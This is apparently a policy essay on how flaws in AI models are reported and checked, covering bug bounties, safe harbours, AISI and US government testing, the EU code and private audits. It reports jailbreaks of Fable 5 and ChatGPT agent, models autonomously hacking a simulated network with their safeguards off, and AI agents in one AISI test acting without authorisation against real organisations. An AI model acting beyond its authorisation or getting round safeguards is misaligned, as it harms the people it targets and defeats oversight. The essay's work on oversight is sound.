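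They proposed a standard report in which testers name the system and its version, describe the flaw and the circumstances, explain which policy the behaviour violates, and state how often the failure occurs. Developers could then treat a 1% failure as a measured rate rather than a bug they failed to reproduce.

They also wanted developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, with a safe harbour for the people who submit them. They called for a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected. If a tester found a flaw in an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Copilot, for example, the centre would send the report to both companies and to other firms that use the model. It could also set a publication date, so that one slow company could not keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

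The centre would attract thieves because it would hold working attacks on flaws that nobody had fixed yet. It could reduce this risk by sending only descriptions at first and releasing the full attack only to companies that confirm they are affected. Dangerous biological findings would need stricter handling than a flaw that leaks a user's calendar.

### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

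Developers have adopted parts of the legal safe harbour. OpenAI promises it in its security rules for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, but does not pay for reports of these issues under the same rules. Testers must use only their own accounts and keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorises disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days. Microsoft has a legal safe harbour for its bounties. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, but says it does not pay for silence. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its clients can adopt.

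These promises differ in scope, and a company can change its own at any time. They also can't bind anyone else, so a customer whose data a tester sees could still complain to a regulator or sue.

The strongest commitment is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators for their tests and findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This covers both halves of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. But the clause applies to evaluators to whom the developer has given access, so it may not protect a tester using an ordinary account.

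American lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mostly from companies' control over their platforms, not from the copyright rule. The new audit laws in Illinois and California deal with auditors whom a company hires, and the Illinois law also protects employees who report dangers, but these provisions don't cover uninvited testers.

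The proposed shared centre has made the least progress. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. The agreement may spread warnings quickly among the largest developers, but it gives outside testers no right to submit a report or learn what happened to it.

### Could a safe harbour protect criminals?

A person who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher when the company catches him. If the safe harbour stopped the company from closing his account or suing him, it would protect the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

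Longpre and colleagues replied that protection should depend on what people did, not on what they say about themselves. Genuine testers report the flaw, avoid harming others and do not keep what they find for their own use. The company can check these facts afterwards and still act against anyone who did not meet these conditions. OpenAI's rules likewise withdraw protection from anyone who uses threats or extortion. Serious criminals also have little to fear from breaching the terms of use, so the threat of a lawsuit mainly deters honest people.

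This is a convincing defence of the legal promise, which places little burden on the company and leaves it free to block dangerous answers. The technical promise is riskier. If a company leaves an account open while someone repeatedly asks for help with a pathogen, that person may get a useful answer before anyone can judge their intentions, and a later review would come too late to prevent it.

Registering researchers in advance would reduce this risk, as long as the body vouching for them checks their identity and purpose, but it would also exclude some talented amateurs, as vetting for the biological bounties does. A company could therefore require registration for tests that might produce instructions for mass-casualty weapons, and offer ordinary users a quick appeal to a human reviewer if it suspends them over anything less dangerous.

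## How government testing and regulation fit with private audits and bounties

Bug bounties and private audits help outsiders find problems, but they rarely let anyone force a company to act. Governments can do five things that private checkers cannot:

- Use classified knowledge. Intelligence agencies know things about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that an ordinary audit firm may not see.
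- Compel access to a company's records and models.
- Set the acceptable level of risk, including for people who never agreed to bear it.
- Punish a company that breaks the rules.
- Stop a release, or withdraw a model that is already in use.

No government yet does all five well. The United Kingdom has skilled testers without legal powers. The European Union has legal powers, but could not use them until August 2026. The United States has forced a company to withdraw two models, but has not published the criteria for doing so.

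### The British test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test.

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), an American security firm helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant an attack route in the network. It told each model to take control of the research systems and left it to work alone, without hints.

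GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about once in 20 tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. AISI reported in April that the best model at the time had solved a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

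The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards and no security staff were watching the network. AISI admitted that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than it intended (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it has shown.

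The test also bears on OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. Zero Energy closely resembles the second description, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models' behaviour supports the Critical rating for both. The test does not prove the rating, because the network was small and simulated and had no human defenders.

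The rating has few consequences outside OpenAI. The company wrote the definition of Critical and decides what safeguards such a model needs, and AISI cannot overrule it. By the time AISI published its results, GPT-6 Astra had been available for at least two months.

Private testers noticed the same trend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of a set of hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The NCSC's contribution would be harder to replace, because it knows how well British organisations defend themselves and an auditor hired by OpenAI would not. The NCSC judged that the newest models could perhaps already break into some British organisations' networks unaided, and told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive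 Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### The American testing centre

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which the Trump administration recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI announced that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements allow tests in classified settings.

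Its staff are good at this work. In 2025 they found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with another technique to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI cites the work as an example of government testing improving security.

The centre is small, however. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times as much as the American centre, counting a loan that brings the centre's total to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also notes that the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American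 centre.

Political decisions have weakened the centre further. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked centre officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

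More money would help the centre recruit experts, since AI companies pay them far more than the government does. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. He told a hearing that it will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

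### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers can show compliance by following the July 2025 code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

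Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable.
- The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

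The first exception sensibly spares minor updates. But the company initially decides whether a new model is as safe as the old one, and it may rely on tests that an outsider would have questioned. The second exception could apply often because there are few qualified evaluators.

The signatory has to explain its reasons in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Officials can therefore challenge weak reasons. The code also lets each signatory set its own limits for acceptable risk, as long as it justifies them.

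Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can also require safety measures, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

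### American access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on this framework authorises compulsory licensing.

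The order bases the designation only on hacking ability, so a model dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might not qualify. It also leaves practical questions open. AEI points out, for example, that the order does not specify whether the 30 days are calendar or working days.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order came after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

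Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 after 19 days. To get the controls lifted, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

Experts dispute whether the finding justified a shutdown. Anthropic said other available models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the jailbreak as narrow and quotes a security executive who thought the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The government disclosed no specific threat that would settle the matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it did not follow a formal test or an agreed threshold.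 The American centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. About two weeks later, the administration approved a broad release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing in practice. He says that other developers saw what happened to Anthropic and will understand a government request as a threat. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, examines the voluntary framework, which the administration finished in August but has not published. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it prevents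 companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Sources told Axios that it applies only to closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk (*Scoop*, 2026).

Conner's description fits the leading closed-model companies well, because two of them have had to wait for the government's permission. But this system may lack the legal basis that a real licensing system would have. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that Congress had not authorized, and the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit for regulating access to a model. A company might still obey an unlawful order, because a court case could last longer than the model's commercial life.

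Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and court review. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are one version of such a power.

### Who does which job

The table compares five ways in which a dangerous fault can come to light.

| Route | Sets the criteria | Gathers the evidence | Checks the checker | Receives the findings | Can act |
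|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The company | Outside testers | Nobody | The company | The company |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The state lists the subjects; the company writes its own framework | An auditor hired by the company | No dedicated body | The company; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The company; the attorney general can seek fines |
| British government test | AISI chooses the tests; the company defines its danger levels | AISI, with access granted by the company | Ministers and Parliament | The company and other agencies; the public gets a summary | The company |
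| EU code and AI Act | The law and the code set the process; the company proposes its risk limits | The company and external evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office, which answers to the courts | The AI Office | The Commission |
| American review before release | Officials, in secret | Government agencies | Courts, if a company sues | Officials, who may inform the developer | The company; the Commerce Department has used export controls |

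No government using these routes has published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Companies mostly choose that limit themselves, and the American threshold is classified. Private auditors cannot legitimately set the limit instead, because the people who would suffer in a catastrophe did not choose those auditors.

Part of the American threshold could safely be public. A government can keep its test questions secret and still say which kinds of ability it measures, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, public or classified, should be only a first screen. Officials would also need to consider changes made after training, how widely people use the model and whether its weights are public.

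### One finding on three routes

Suppose that a single prompt makes a company's model answer dangerous questions about biology, and that the same prompt works on two competitors' models.

If a bounty hunter discovers the prompt, she reports it to the company. Her report stalls if staff can't reproduce the result or decide it is out of scope, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from warning anyone else. Even if the company pays her and improves its filter, the two competitors and the government may never hear about the prompt.

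An auditor who discovers a serious weakness in a company's filter puts it in her report. Illinois officials receive only the redacted version, so they might learn that the weakness exists but not enough to recognise it elsewhere. The auditor would probably also owe the company confidentiality, so she could not freely warn its competitors.

AISI could tell the company, try the prompt on other developers' models and brief the intelligence agencies. This is the best of the three routes for warning everyone affected. But AISI can't order a repair, so the company can leave the flaw unfixed if it disagrees about the danger. In the United States, the finding might also go no further than the government, since the American centre no longer publishes its assessments and no company or agency has to follow its advice.

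The Fable 5 finding moved too quickly instead. It led to a worldwide shutdown before anyone had publicly established how serious it was.

A public version of the shared reporting centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed could reduce both problems. Companies, auditors and government testers would send it their most serious confirmed findings. The centre would have a few days to reproduce each finding and grade the danger before warning other developers. Companies would have to pass on bounty reports as well as audit findings.

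### Private auditors or public inspectors

The Associated Press quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asking what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is for private bodies to do most of the testing under government supervision.

Private groups can hire experts more easily. The funding commitments METR announced in August are about seven times the American centre's annual budget. Private groups can also start quickly, as METR did at Anthropic, whereas the EU waited a year between applying its rules for general-purpose models and enforcing them. Governments can also act quickly, as with the June order, but that speed meant forgoing a proper process.

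Using several private auditors also prevents one government from controlling all the evidence. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model and denying it to the Democrats. The June order raised a less extreme version of this problem. Because the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the government was acting for safety or retaliating. If several independent auditors had published similar findings, the order would have been easier to trust or to challenge.

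On the other hand, private auditors have a poor record when they depend on the companies they audit, as in Gujarat. Public inspectors don't have this conflict of interest. AISI can also test systems across the whole industry, whereas a company's own auditor could not test its competitors' systems. According to AISI, it had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025 and could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

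Public bodies can also test models whose developers would never hire a Western auditor. AISI and the American centre have jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A private group could also download and test open models, but it would need funding.

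Government testers also make mistakes. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since strengthened its security and says more work remains. Public funding does not guarantee independence either. The American centre has no commercial clients, but the administration could still stop it from publishing.

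The best arrangement would probably leave routine testing to private auditors and give a public body the power to appoint them, repeat some of their work and run the classified tests. The public body would need a legal duty to publish its findings, with only the dangerous details removed, and a director whom politicians could not dismiss at will.

The re-checks would be affordable. Repeating a fifth of the work in five AAL-2 audits would cost about as much as one such audit. At the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate of an audit's cost, that is roughly a tenth of the American centre's annual budget. The law is a larger obstacle than cost, because developers can still refuse to give the centre their models.
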